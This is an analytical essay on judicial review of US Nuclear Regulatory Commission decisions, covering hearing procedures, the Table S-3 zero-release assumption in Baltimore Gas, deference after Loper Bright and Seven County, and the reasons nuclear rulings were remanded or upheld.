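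The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) put a modified version of this plan into force. In most reactor cases, each side had to hand over relevant documents automatically, and opponents lost the right to demand more through discovery. Board members would normally question the witnesses themselves. A party could cross-examine only if the board found this necessary for an adequate record.

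Citizens Awareness Network, an anti-nuclear group in New England, and others challenged the rule in the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. They argued that section 189 required a hearing on the record and therefore triggered the APA's formal procedures. In *Citizens Awareness Network v. United States* (2004), the court avoided this question by holding that the new hearings satisfied those procedures even if they applied. The APA gives parties no right to discovery and allows only the cross-examination needed for "a full and true disclosure of the facts". The NRC assured the judges that its own test for cross-examination meant the same thing.

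The court relied on that assurance and warned that opponents could sue again if the NRC applied the rule differently. Judge Lipez agreed with the result but was unhappy that the NRC had designed the rule on the theory that the APA's formal requirements did not bind the agency, then defended it in court by saying that the rule met them.

### Three tracks and a completion date

The NRC's latest hearing rule, announced on 30 October 2026 and published on 3 November, mostly keeps these rights but gives everyone less time to use them. Gayed, who writes an investment newsletter, lists the rule's schedules in days from the notice that invites hearing requests.

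| Track | Typical cases | Time to request a hearing | Target for completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The most complex, such as a reactor with no previously approved design | 60 days | 262 days |
| Focused | Most licence renewals and changes that a company requests | 45 days | 217 days |
| Expedited | Small increases in a reactor's permitted power, among others | 30 days | 147 to 162 days |

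In a Standard case, the board has up to 35 days after the last written reply to rule on a hearing request, and then 135 days to decide the dispute. Requests take 60 days, which leaves 32 for replies, so the board would admit or reject contentions by about day 127. The earlier model schedule of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed 140 days for that ruling, so the early stage of a complex case is only slightly faster. Most of the time saved comes afterwards, because the evidence stage used to take nine months or longer. Gayed also reports that the NRC expects most whole proceedings to take 11 to 13.5 months, which probably includes an appeal to the commissioners.

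Once a board admits a contention, the hearing must begin immediately unless the staff cannot yet take a position or a party plans to ask the board to dispose of the issue without a hearing. The NRC's general counsel said this could happen "within a matter of weeks". Written hearings become the norm. The staff no longer have to compile a separate hearing file, and parties generally need not disclose internal text and voice messages. An appeal to the Commission is due in 20 days, down from 25.

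The final rule is milder than the March proposal. The law firm Pillsbury described a plan to split some cases into two rounds, with opponents first proving standing and then defending their contentions. The NRC dropped that plan and a proposed requirement that opponents submit more of their evidence at the start. It lengthened several decision deadlines by 10 to 20 days and kept the right of people without lawyers to represent themselves. It did not make contentions harder to admit, and Newsroom America reports that licensing standards are unchanged.

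The NRC estimates that an applicant will spend 3,025 hours on an average proceeding, down from 3,925. Opponents may not see similar savings. Morgan Lewis's *Up & Atom* predicts that the shorter deadlines will require more effort early on. A volunteer group has 60 days to find problems in an application that a company has had years to prepare.

### Which objections could a court hear?

Under *Vermont Yankee*, a challenger must identify a law that the schedule breaks, so it is not enough to argue that 60 days is too short or that live testimony would be better. Anyone challenging the rule as a whole must petition within 60 days, by early January 2027, but an opponent in a later case can still object to how the NRC applied it.

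The most promising objection concerns hearings that start before the staff finish their review. Suppose a board rejects a group's contention in month six, and in month ten the staff's safety evaluation reveals a weakness that nobody outside the agency knew about. The group would have to file a new contention late. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission said in *Streamlining the NRC's Contested Hearing Process*, its summary of the March proposal, that it wanted to stop late challenges from delaying licences unnecessarily.

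The D.C. Circuit has ruled both for and against the NRC on related questions. In 1984 it held that the NRC could not exclude the results of emergency exercises from licensing hearings, because the agency relied on those results in its decisions and section 189 entitled opponents to a hearing on them. In 1990 it upheld a rule that made opponents state their contentions before the staff's reports appeared, but it left them free to object if the NRC later used the rule to shut out important new information. The 2026 schedule would therefore probably survive a general challenge, but a refusal to hear a serious problem first revealed in the staff's evaluation might not.

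An opponent could also rely on the APA's requirements for formal hearings, which let an agency take evidence in writing for an initial licence only if this does not prejudice a party. A group that could show that the case depended on a particular engineer's credibility would have a reasonable claim to question that engineer, and the First Circuit's warning would support it. The argument is strongest for uranium enrichment plants, which the new rule moves from trial-type procedures to the simpler ones. The Atomic Energy Act requires those hearings to be on the record, so the NRC cannot argue that the APA's formal requirements do not apply to them. For reactors, a court might finally have to decide what section 189 means, and since 2024 courts have decided such questions without deferring to the agency's reading.

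The NRC must also give adequate reasons for the rule, as it must for any other. It received 33 comment submissions and had to answer the significant ones. It justified faster hearings partly by finding that the old evidence stage took longer on average than the nine months it had planned. A challenger would do better to look for a specific comment that the agency ignored, such as a warning about contentions based on unfinished reviews, than to argue that slower hearings produce safer reactors.

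## How far do courts defer on uncertain risks?

Judges defer most to a regulator when it predicts something that nobody can yet measure, such as whether buried waste will leak in 10,000 years. The regulator must still admit what it does not know and explain why it can decide anyway. The leading case on this deference came from the same litigation as *Vermont Yankee*, after the NRC had reopened its fuel-cycle rule and spent nearly three years improving the record.

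### One line in Table S-3

The rule's fixed values, known as Table S-3, covered the environmental effects of supplying fuel to a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor for a year and dealing with the waste. Staff studying a proposed plant copied these figures into its environmental impact statement instead of working them out again. The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1982) reproduces the final version. A year's fuel cycle used about 11.4 billion gallons of water, took up 13 acres of land permanently and released 400,000 curies of krypton-85, a radioactive gas. (The curie is a unit of radioactivity.)

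The table listed 11 million curies for the most dangerous solid waste. In the column for environmental effects, the NRC wrote only "Buried at Federal Repository". It assumed that none of this waste would escape once the government had sealed the repository. Lawyers called this the zero-release assumption. The NRC expected the repository to be in a bed of salt several hundred metres underground, but no such repository existed, and the United States still has none for waste from commercial reactors.

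The AEC had made the same assumption in 1974 by leaving the entry out. The NRC stated it openly in an interim rule in 1977 and kept it in the final rule of 1979. Under all three versions of the rule, a licensing board could not consider the chance that the assumption was wrong.

Other figures in the table were deliberately high. The NRC assumed that all the radioactive gases in the used fuel would escape during the 6 to 20 years when the repository was open. It also overestimated how much fuel a reactor consumes and underestimated how well filters work. It reasoned that these high figures offset any excess optimism about the sealed repository.

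### The 1982 ruling

Judge Bazelon, writing for two of the three judges on the D.C. Circuit panel, held that the rule kept uncertainty about the repository out of licensing decisions. He considered two ways to interpret the zero.

If the NRC meant its assumption of zero release as a prediction of fact, Bazelon thought it was plainly wrong. An agency may leave an effect out of its environmental study if there is no significant risk of it, but not merely because the effect is unlikely. Otherwise, an agency could dismiss any uncertain risk by predicting that the harm would not happen. Government geologists had testified about technical doubts, and a federal review group had reported that zero release "cannot be assured". The NRC itself agreed it was uncertain whether anyone would find a suitable site and whether the repository would work as expected.

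Bazelon thought it more likely that the commissioners meant to consider the risk themselves, once, on behalf of every licensing board. He accepted that they could do this, but said they then had to take the result into account in the licensing decisions somehow. Instead, they had considered the uncertainty "alone, in a vacuum" and told the boards to treat the risk as zero.

Suppose that a plant's benefits exceed its other costs by $5 million, and that there is a 10% chance that its waste will leak and do $100 million of damage. The expected cost of a leak is $10 million, which outweighs the $5 million, but a board that has to enter zero for this risk would still approve the plant.

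Bazelon accepted the high figures for gases and liquids. He reasoned that a board has taken full account of the risk if it assumes the worst reasonably foreseeable release and still finds the plant worthwhile. He objected only to simplifications that understated the risk.

Judge Wilkey dissented. According to *Vermont Yankee Revisited* (McChesney, 1983), he thought the NRC had disclosed the uncertainties and reasonably concluded that safe disposal was probable. He accused his colleagues of casting the court as "high public protector of all that is good" against the nuclear age.

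### Three grounds for upholding the rule

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983), all eight participating U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to reverse. Justice O'Connor agreed with Bazelon that an agency must factor every significant environmental risk into its decision. As McChesney observed, the two courts disagreed only about whether the NRC had done so. O'Connor considered the rule unlawful only if the NRC had been arbitrary in concluding that the uncertainty was too small to change any individual licensing decision, and she gave three reasons why it had not been.

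The NRC used the assumption only to supply a figure for the cost-benefit analysis of individual plants, not to choose a disposal method or a site. Other proceedings would deal with those choices, and one would consider whether the country could dispose of the waste safely at all. Since every plant would send its waste to the same repository, it made sense to settle the figure once.

One of the commissioners, Victor Gilinsky, had agreed that waste would not decide individual cases, and called it "naive" to think that fuel-cycle releases could tip the balance for one plant and not for another. But he also wanted the NRC to decide openly whether it should license any reactors before solving the waste problem, instead of hiding a favourable answer behind a table of numbers. This is a good objection to relying on the table's limited purpose. A risk too small to decide any one licence may still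 be large enough, added up over a hundred reactors, to affect whether the country should build them, so some other proceeding has to consider the total.

O'Connor also relied on the table's estimates being cautious overall. The zero for releases after sealing was only one entry, and the NRC could offset a possible underestimate there with an overestimate of releases before sealing. Bazelon had himself accepted that an agency could weigh the costs and benefits common to all plants and give licensing boards only the net result.

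An offset like this works only if the two errors are similarly important. Krypton-85 loses half its radioactivity in about 11 years, while some of the buried waste stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. The Court did not compare the harm each might do. The argument therefore depends heavily on the staff's separate finding that even a failed repository would probably do little damage.

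Her last reason is the one later courts quote. The NRC was making predictions within its special expertise "at the frontiers of science". When a court examines that kind of judgement, as opposed to a simple finding of fact, it "must generally be at its most deferential".

### What the NRC had put in writing

That sentence is easy to read too broadly without the several pages O'Connor had already spent on the NRC's own explanation. The record included more than 1,100 pages of prepared testimony and 1,200 pages of oral hearings. She called the volume impressive, but thought it far more important that the NRC's published statement showed the agency had digested the material and disclosed the substantial risks.

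In the statement, the NRC identified the main danger as water getting into the repository, dissolving the waste and carrying it to the surface. A geological fault, a meteor or human digging could let the water in. The NRC explained why it thought this improbable, and added that salt tends to close up again after some kinds of breach. It called the evidence that a suitable site would be found "tentative but favorable". The NRC said it would not pass these doubts on to licensing boards because reactor cases touched on waste only peripherally and it saw no advantage in having each board weigh them again.

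The staff had published more detailed studies, in which they estimated that a meteor big enough to damage the repository would hit any given square kilometre once in 50 trillion years, and that a fault would cut through a particular salt basin in New Mexico once in 25 billion years. They also traced the path of contaminated water from a failed repository and found the consequences insignificant. They admitted that nobody could rigorously verify predictions over such long periods.

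These calculations concerned physical events. The federal review group that Bazelon cited had warned that institutional problems might be harder to solve than technical ones, and the lack of a repository suggests the group was right.

No party seriously disputed the NRC's view that safe disposal of the waste was likely, so the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide only what the agency could do about the remaining doubt. The Court did not decide that the waste would never leak. It also did not hold that an agency may ignore a risk because it is uncertain, since the NRC had described the uncertainty and given a reason for leaving it out of individual cases.

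The justices did not approve the thin record of 1974 either. The parties had agreed that judges could review all three versions of the rule using everything the agency had gathered by 1979. O'Connor left "for another day" how to treat an agency that explains itself adequately only later. By the time she wrote, the NRC had supplied much of the explanation that Judge Tamm had found missing in 1976.

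O'Connor was less comfortable with how the NRC had spread its reasoning across several documents. Readers of Table S-3 had to look elsewhere to learn how uncertain the zero-release assumption was, although federal guidelines called for environmental statements that people could understand without much cross-referencing. She accepted this because the staff studies were public and the NRC had proposed adding a plain explanation to the table.

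The decision removed doubt about some 90 licences and permits issued since 1974. McChesney found it hard to fault as a reading of NEPA, but worried that agencies could now deal with very large uncertainties in a few paragraphs. She suggested that a better statute might require agencies to disclose and consider uncertainty more fully where the possible harm is greater.

### State Farm, eighteen days later

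The same month, the Court ruled against the car-safety agency in *State Farm*. Both agencies had based their decisions on uncertainty. The NRC explained why its doubts would not change the outcome of a licence application, but the car-safety agency did not explain why its doubts justified dropping the whole restraint requirement.

The cases also differed in subject matter. Judges can follow an argument about whether drivers will reattach a seat belt, and surveys offered some evidence on that question, but judges have no comparable way to check a forecast of how salt beds will behave over hundreds of thousands of years.

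Adler therefore sees no conflict between the two decisions. Scholars who consider *State Farm* unusual point out that agencies won 92% of the 64 arbitrariness challenges the Supreme Court decided over roughly three decades from its 1982 term. But this figure is weak evidence about ordinary cases, because the justices choose which cases to hear and may often choose ones where a lower court has been too hard on an agency. The Regulatory Review's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026) urges the Court to keep applying a strong version of *State Farm*.

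### The argument over super-deference

Scholars call the extra deference in *Baltimore Gas* "super-deference". Adler collects four arguments for it. Agencies employ scientists and engineers experienced in the field, while federal judges are generalists. Agencies can also revise their views as the evidence changes. Scientific judgements often involve policy choices, such as how cautious to be when data are incomplete. Finally, Congress gave these decisions to the agencies. Adler accepts these arguments for ordinary cases but thinks courts should not defer in this way when a regulation restricts a constitutional right.

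Elliott (2021) thinks lawyers have turned a passing remark into a doctrine, and that judges are sometimes tempted to create doctrines that excuse them from hard or unpleasant work. The opinion gives him some support, since the remark was only one of three reasons and included the word "generally".

Scoville (2022) is more worried about politics. Presidents now control agencies more closely, and she argues that super-deference lets officials disguise political decisions as scientific ones. The two can easily merge, as they did in O'Connor's own opinion. She treated the zero-release assumption as a scientific prediction when she explained why courts should defer to it, but called it "a policy judgment" in her conclusion. Defenders would say it was both. If so, a court should at least expect the agency to explain the policy part, which a judge can assess without scientific training.

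One proposed answer is to make the deference conditional. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program suggests asking five questions:

- Does the decision require technical expertise?
- Does the agency still have that expertise?
- Did it consult or rely on its experts?
- If it departed from their advice, did it have a scientific justification?
- Can outsiders trace the scientific process?

The full paper, *When is Expertise Based Deference Warranted* (2025), applies these questions to the EPA's proposal to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The questions would also matter for the NRC, because a narrower role for its advisory committee gives it fewer independent opinions to rely on. Courts have not adopted the questions as a test, but they can already ask many of them under *State Farm*.

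### What courts do in practice

According to Adler, lower courts have generally followed *Baltimore Gas*, even when they do not cite it. The D.C. Circuit has promised "an extreme degree of deference" to the EPA's evaluation of scientific data. But in his examples, judges stop deferring when an agency refuses to consider evidence or contradicts known facts.

In 1999 the D.C. Circuit reviewed the EPA's tighter limit on ground-level ozone. Ozone is harmful to breathe, but it also blocks ultraviolet light, and commenters submitted studies suggesting that reducing it would cause more skin cancer and cataracts. The EPA gave the studies no weight because it thought the Clean Air Act concerned only the harm from breathing ozone. The court disagreed, since the Act required the agency to consider "all identifiable effects". On remand, the EPA examined the evidence, found it too weak to justify relaxing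 the limit, and kept the standard. Adler thinks the EPA would probably have won the first time if it had given that explanation.

Five years earlier, the same court had rejected the EPA's decision to list an industrial chemical called MDI as a high-risk air pollutant. The EPA had used a computer model that treated MDI as a gas, despite undisputed evidence that it is a solid at the temperatures in question. The judges accepted that a model need not fit every chemical perfectly, but they found that this model had no rational relationship to how MDI behaves. They also found that the EPA had only speculated that MDI might still spread as a gas.

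Other scholars doubt that there is a consistent rule of extra deference. In *Rethinking Judicial Review of Expert Agencies*, Fisher and colleagues (2015) say the belief that courts are most deferential when they review agency science is "crumbling" under closer study. They report that Meazell, who examined the cases in 2011, gave up looking for a pattern in them. Adler's evidence does not settle the disagreement because he relies on quoted opinions and selected cases. These are better evidence of how judges describe their approach than of how often agencies win because of it.

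### Loper Bright: the meaning of statutes

Courts used to defer to agencies on legal questions as well. Under *Chevron v. NRDC*, a 1984 decision about air pollution, a judge had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if the judge would have read it differently. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Fishing companies had challenged a federal rule that made them pay for monitors on their boats, and lower courts had upheld the rule by deferring to the agency's reading of the fisheries law.

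In *Loper Bright*, Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, relied on section 706 of the APA, which requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law". He contrasted this with other parts of the section, under which courts review agencies' policy choices and factual findings deferentially. The decision therefore left the deference in *Baltimore Gas* unchanged. Soon afterwards, the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the EPA's limit on emissions of ethylene oxide, a toxic gas. Foley Hoag's *Some Evidence that Deference to Agency Technical Decisions May Survive Loper-Bright* cites that ruling as a sign that judges would still defer on technical findings.

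The NRC's reading of the Atomic Energy Act can still persuade a court but no longer binds it. That reading should carry the most weight if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the provision and has kept to it, or if it depends on technical facts that the NRC knows well. The agency's recent argument that reactor hearings need not be on the record is weaker by this measure, because it reversed a long-standing practice. Chief Justice Roberts said that past decisions upholding agency actions under *Chevron* remain good law.

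When a statute deliberately leaves a choice to an agency, the court decides how much discretion Congress gave it and then asks only whether the agency used that discretion reasonably. *De Novo Review Is Working*, published by Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which favours limits on agency power, accepts that broad words such as "appropriate" can give an agency this discretion. "Adequate protection" probably does too, since Congress left the phrase undefined. But the rule that the NRC cannot consider cost when it sets that standard concerns the limits of its discretion, which judges would decide for themselves.

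Bolinder (2026), one of the lawyers for the fishing companies, argues in *Dodging Chevron's Redux* that courts should separate the question of whether an agency has the power to act from the question of how it uses that power. A judge who combines them may defer to the agency on the law, as under *Chevron*, or may replace the agency's policy choice with the court's own. He wants courts to be stricter on the first question and more lenient on the second. The distinction is sensible, but greater leniency does not follow from it, because a court can leave the choice to the agency and still insist on a full explanation.

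### Seven County: the scope of environmental studies

A year later, the Supreme Court widened deference under NEPA. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, studied the line's effects on wetlands, recreation and other matters. It noted that the line might lead to more drilling in the basin and more refining elsewhere, but did not fully analyse either. The board thought these effects were too speculative and outside its power to regulate (Bendisz, 2026). A Colorado county and environmental groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit found the study inadequate.

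The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to none in May 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. It held that NEPA did not require the board to study projects separate from the railway in time or place, and it told courts to give agencies substantial deference. According to Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025), that deference now covers a study's scope and level of detail, which effects count as significant and which alternatives the agency examines. Columbia considers this an expansion because *Baltimore Gas* had called for special deference on predictions and scientific judgements, while most of these newer questions are partly legal.

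Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, finds it hard to reconcile such broad deference with the Court's rejection of *Chevron* a year before. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Seven County v. Eagle County* reconciles the two by reading NEPA itself as a grant of wide discretion. That reading works well for the level of detail, because NEPA cannot specify how many pages a study should spend on wetlands, but less well for scope, because the justices decided for themselves that NEPA does not reach separate projects. That is the kind of legal ruling *Loper Bright* requires.

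The Court also accepted that an approval can stand while the agency corrects a flaw in its environmental study, as Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* points out. A successful NEPA claim may therefore bring a reactor's opponents only a longer study. The D.C. Circuit relied on both *Baltimore Gas* and *Seven County* when it ruled for the NRC in *Beyond Nuclear* in 2026.

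### Who decides what in a nuclear case

Taken together, these decisions probably divide the main questions as follows.

| Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|
| May the NRC consider cost when it defines adequate protection? | The court, using its own reading of the Atomic Energy Act |
| Does the Act require a reactor hearing to be on the record? | The court, though a long-standing NRC view may help persuade it |
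| How much risk does adequate protection allow? | The NRC, within the limits that the court finds in the Act |
| How likely is a severe accident, or a leak from a repository? | The NRC, with the most deference where it must predict beyond the available data |
| How much detail does an environmental study need, and which alternatives should it cover? | The NRC, with substantial deference |
| Must the study cover a separate project that the reactor makes possible, such as a factory that will buy its electricity? | Usually no, after *Seven County* |
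| Did the NRC deal with a serious objection and explain its choice? | The court, by comparing the explanation with the record |

The hardest disputes will combine law and fact. Suppose that the NRC renews a licence although its staff can inspect only a fifth of an ageing pipe. Opponents will argue that, as a matter of law, "reasonable assurance" requires more evidence. The NRC will reply that the size of the sample is a technical question, and that its engineers judged it large enough. In *Loper Bright*, Roberts discussed cases from the 1940s in which the Supreme Court deferred to agencies when they applied a statutory term to particular facts, but he noted that the Court had not done so consistently. The NRC's decision would be less likely to be overturned if the NRC first stated what "reasonable assurance" requires and then explained separately why inspecting a fifth of the pipe was enough.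 A judge who disagreed with the legal definition could then correct it without redoing the engineering analysis.

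## Why were some nuclear decisions sent back and others upheld?

Nuclear regulators have mostly lost in court because they failed to address a question, and seldom because judges disagreed with their conclusions. In five well-known rulings against them between 1989 and 2013, the agency had given no reason for a choice, departed from advice that Congress had told it to follow, or dismissed a risk without analysing it. When the NRC won in 2016 and 2026, it had published a long analysis of the risk in dispute, and the judges tolerated some gaps.

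### A refusal with no stated reason

After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, the NRC tightened its fire rules in 1980. One rule lets a plant protect its backup shutdown equipment with a barrier that withstands fire for an hour. The Indian Point 3 reactor in Westchester County, New York, used a barrier material called Hemyc, but Hemyc shrank in NRC tests in 2005 and did not last the hour. Entergy, which ran the plant, applied in July 2006 for an exemption that would require only 30 minutes of protection in two areas. In August 2007 it asked for 24 minutes in one of them, because it could not guarantee 30.

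The NRC granted the exemption in September 2007. The same day, it published its environmental assessment, the shorter study an agency uses to decide whether it needs a full impact statement. It had not invited comments during the previous 15 months. Richard Brodsky, a state legislator, and two environmental groups asked the agency to reopen the matter. They submitted a statement from an experienced fire-safety engineer, who called the 24-minute figure "entirely unrealistic". The NRC refused, saying only that the Atomic Energy Act gave them no right to a hearing.

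The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld the NRC's safety judgement in a separate order. In *Brodsky v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Comm'n*, Judge Raggi (2013) sent back only the issue of public involvement. Regulations under NEPA told agencies to involve the public in environmental assessments "to the extent practicable", and the NRC had never explained why it involved nobody. Its lawyers argued that there was no real controversy because the exemption posed no environmental risk, but Raggi replied that the opponents disputed exactly that. The lawyers also pointed out that the NRC had put two relevant documents online in 2007. Nothing in the record showed that the agency had relied on this when it refused public involvement, so the argument came too late, as in *Chenery*.

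The ruling is consistent with *Vermont Yankee* because the duty to involve the public came from a regulation. It is also narrow, since Raggi did not say how much public involvement the NRC owed and denied that agencies must always explain how much they allow. A few sentences of explanation in the original record might have been enough. Later exemptions may not raise the issue. The NRC's *Entergy Nuclear Operations, Inc., Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit 3* (2013) notes that the agency has since excluded certain exemptions from environmental assessment, and the White House council that wrote the NEPA regulations withdrew them in 2025.

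### Advice that the EPA had to follow

An agency can also explain its decision fully and still lose in court because Congress has limited its options. In 1992 Congress told the EPA to set radiation limits for a planned waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. The limits had to be "based upon and consistent with" the findings of the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government on scientific questions. The EPA's 2001 rule required the Department of Energy to limit releases for 10,000 years, but some of the waste would stay radioactive far longer. Neptunium-237, for example, takes more than two million years to lose half its radioactivity.

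In *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), the D.C. Circuit held that the 10,000-year period was inconsistent with the Academy's findings. According to Resilience's *Court Deals Blow to Effort to Bury Nuclear Waste in Nevada* (2004), the judges quoted a statement in an Academy report that a million years was possible. The court vacated the 10,000-year period in the EPA's rule and the part of the NRC's licensing rule that copied it, but rejected every other challenge to the two rules.

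The Yucca Mountain case, like *Baltimore Gas*, concerned waste that will last many times longer than recorded history. But no statute in *Baltimore Gas* named an outside body whose findings the NRC had to follow, so the judges had little to compare with the agency's prediction. In the Yucca Mountain case, the judges could compare the rule with the Academy's report without forming their own view of the geology. Congress could likewise require a regulator to follow an outside body's findings wherever it does not want to rely on the regulator's judgement alone.

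### A policy statement in place of an analysis

The Limerick plant in Pennsylvania is 25 miles from Philadelphia. When the NRC was considering an operating licence for the plant, it expected about seven million people to live within 50 miles of the site by 2000. Limerick Ecology Action, a citizens' group, wanted the NRC to consider design changes that would make a severe accident less harmful. One was a filtered vent, which releases pressure from the building around the reactor while trapping much of the radioactive material. The NRC had already sponsored studies of such designs, including some for Limerick.

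The environmental impact statement reviewed the risk of severe accidents at length but did not discuss these design changes. When the group objected, an NRC appeal board refused to consider the subject. It relied on a 1985 policy statement, in which the Commission had said that existing plants posed no undue risk and that individual licensing cases should not deal with such measures.

In *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989), the NRC argued before the Third Circuit that a plant that met the Atomic Energy Act's safety standard, adequate protection, needed no further study under NEPA. Judge Becker found no support for this in either statute. Adequate protection allows some risk, and the NRC's own environmental regulations required it to consider ways of reducing harm.

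The NRC could not rely on its policy statement either. It told the court that the statement was not a binding rule, but the appeal board had treated it as one. Becker wrote that the agency "cannot have it both ways". An agency that applies a policy statement in a particular case must defend the policy as if the statement did not exist, and the NRC had not done so.

The agency also relied on *Baltimore Gas*, where the Supreme Court had let it settle an environmental question for all plants at once. Becker thought a single answer worked for waste because all of it would go to the same repository. But the risk from an accident is its probability multiplied by its consequences, and the consequences depend on how many people live nearby. Suppose two identical reactors each have a one-in-100,000 chance per year of an accident that would kill 20 people at a remote site and 2,000 near a city. The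 expected number of deaths is 100 times higher near the city, so a filter that costs too much at the first plant could be worth buying at the second.

Finally, the NRC's lawyers argued that severe accidents were too unlikely to need study. Neither the appeal board nor the Commission had relied on such a finding, so the court could not accept this argument under *Chenery*. Becker also doubted that the agency could have made that finding after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, or after spending $50 million on research into such accidents.

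The same group lost its challenge over sabotage. The NRC staff had written that nobody yet had a method for estimating the probability of sabotage, and that the extra risk fell within the uncertainty they had already stated for other accidents. The group offered too little evidence that a better analysis was possible. The staff's short explanation was enough because it addressed the question, unlike the long discussion of accidents, which left out design changes.

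### When is a risk too remote to study?

NEPA does not require agencies to study "remote and speculative" risks, and the NRC has used this exception for terrorism. When a California utility wanted to store used fuel at its Diablo Canyon plant, a local group called San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace asked the NRC to study the environmental effects of an attack on the storage site. The agency refused, citing four reasons from an earlier decision. It had said that an attack was too far removed from the expected consequences of a licence, and that nobody could estimate its probability, so the analysis would mean little. It had also said that NEPA did not require agencies to study the worst case, and that a public process was the wrong place to discuss security.

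In *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that these reasons did not justify a blanket refusal to consider terrorism. The judges treated the dispute as mainly legal, so they deferred less than they would have on a technical point. The group had argued that the storage site would be a prime target and would make an attack on the whole plant more likely. The NRC had declared attacks too speculative without answering this argument. The judges also found the NRC's position hard to reconcile with the "top to bottom" security review it had begun after the September 2001 attacks.

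The Third Circuit disagreed in 2009. New Jersey had asked the NRC to study the effects of an air attack before renewing the Oyster Creek plant's licence. The court found these effects too speculative and remote for the renewal to count as their cause. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) criticised the judges for reaching this conclusion without considering NEPA's purposes. The NRC said in 2013 that it would follow the Ninth Circuit's ruling only in the western states under that court's jurisdiction. *Seven County* probably strengthens the NRC's position elsewhere, since it gives agencies more freedom to decide which effects to study.

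The NRC also cited the Third Circuit's view that taking precautions against a risk does not create a duty to study it. This is a reasonable answer to the point about the security review, because an agency may guard against a very unlikely event if the damage would be terrible. But an agency that spends heavily on precautions can hardly say that the probability is zero, which matters under a test the D.C. Circuit later applied to used fuel.

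In 2010 the NRC decided that used fuel could safely stay at reactor sites for 60 years after a plant's licence ended, up from 30. It also found "reasonable assurance" that a permanent repository would be available "when necessary". By 2012 the government had abandoned Yucca Mountain and had no other site planned. Chief Judge Sentelle (2012), in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, pointed out that reasonable assurance of success still leaves a real chance of failure. The NRC had not studied what would happen if no repository opened. Its lawyers cited Table S-3, but that table assumes a repository exists.

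The NRC made a related mistake about fires. Used fuel can catch fire if it is exposed to air, for example after a pool loses its water. The agency had found such a fire very unlikely but had not examined how much damage it would do. Sentelle held that an agency must consider both the probability and the consequences of a harm unless the probability is effectively zero.

Suppose the chance of a fire during the storage period is one in 100,000. If a fire would do $10 million of damage, the expected loss is $100, but if it would do $500 billion, the expected loss is $5 million. Probability alone therefore does not determine whether the risk matters. Sentelle added that the NRC might still find the overall risk insignificant after considering both probability and damage, and that courts would give that judgement considerable deference.

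### Safety rules as part of an analysis

Sentelle's opinion also rejected the NRC's reliance on its monitoring programme and on the harmlessness of past leaks from the pools. The past leaks, he wrote, might have been harmless because of conditions at particular sites "or even sheer luck". He read the monitoring argument as a claim that leaks would not occur because the NRC was "on duty", which was not a scientific finding about what would happen over up to nearly a century. Later cases depend on how broadly this part of the ruling applies.

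The NRC wrote a new study, and opponents sued again. In the D.C. Circuit's *State of New York v. NRC* (2016), they repeated the complaint about monitoring and argued that the agency had ignored alternatives, miscalculated the effects of storage and relied on unreasonable assumptions. The court upheld the study. As Garcia later explained, the NRC had now analysed future leaks directly and cited monitoring only as one reason somebody would probably notice a leak. The judges also accepted predictions based on incomplete data where the record supported the agency's assumptions.

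Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club made the same complaint about ageing parts in 2026, and lost. Garcia held that the NRC had used its safety rules to "support, rather than replace" its analysis. To estimate the probability and consequences of severe accidents, the agency had assumed that components would fail at a constant rate as a plant aged. The rules on ageing supported that assumption. To renew its licence, a company must satisfy the NRC that it will manage the ageing of passive parts, such as pipes. It must also keep monitoring active parts, such as pumps. The challengers had no concrete evidence that these programmes would fail. The internal NRC documents they cited, which described gaps in knowledge in 2014, had led to years of further research and updated guidance.

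One way to apply Garcia's distinction is to cross out every mention of safety rules and see what remains. The 2010 decision on leaks would contain little except a record of past leaks, while the 2024 study would still contain a full estimate of accident risk, with one assumption less well supported.

The distinction is still less firm than it sounds. The failure rate will stay constant only if companies follow the rules and the NRC enforces them for decades, which is close to saying that the agency will do its job. If enforcement weakens, the estimate will be too low. The ruling is easier to defend because the NRC showed that its estimate could be far too low without changing the result.

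### How wide was the margin?

The new estimate of severe accident risk was, on average, about 120 times lower than the NRC's 1996 bounding value. If ageing doubled the whole risk and climate change doubled it again, the result would still be only about a thirtieth of the 1996 value, which the NRC had already called small.

The NRC also predicted that other factors would raise the risk four- or five-fold, and it is unclear from Garcia's opinion whether the figure of 120 already includes them. According to one passage, the agency reached the figure after adding new elements, such as the risk from earthquakes. In another, the increase is a separate effect, which the 120-fold fall outweighs. The margin is 120 if the figure includes the increase, and 30 or 24 (120 divided by four or five) if it does not. The NRC would probably have won either way, but its claim that the risk would have to rise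 more than a hundredfold is correct only if the figure includes the increase.

The opinion also repeats an arithmetical mistake by quoting the NRC's phrase "decrease of more than 10,000 percent". An estimate like this can't fall by more than 100%, and a 120-fold reduction is a fall of about 99.2%. A percentage above 10,000 is possible only in the other direction, since going from the new estimate to the old one would be a rise of 11,900%. The mistake did not affect the outcome, but it could make the margin look bigger than it is.

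Because 120 is an average, some plants may have much smaller margins. An opponent can ask the NRC to waive the generic finding for a particular plant, but must submit an affidavit describing the special circumstances.

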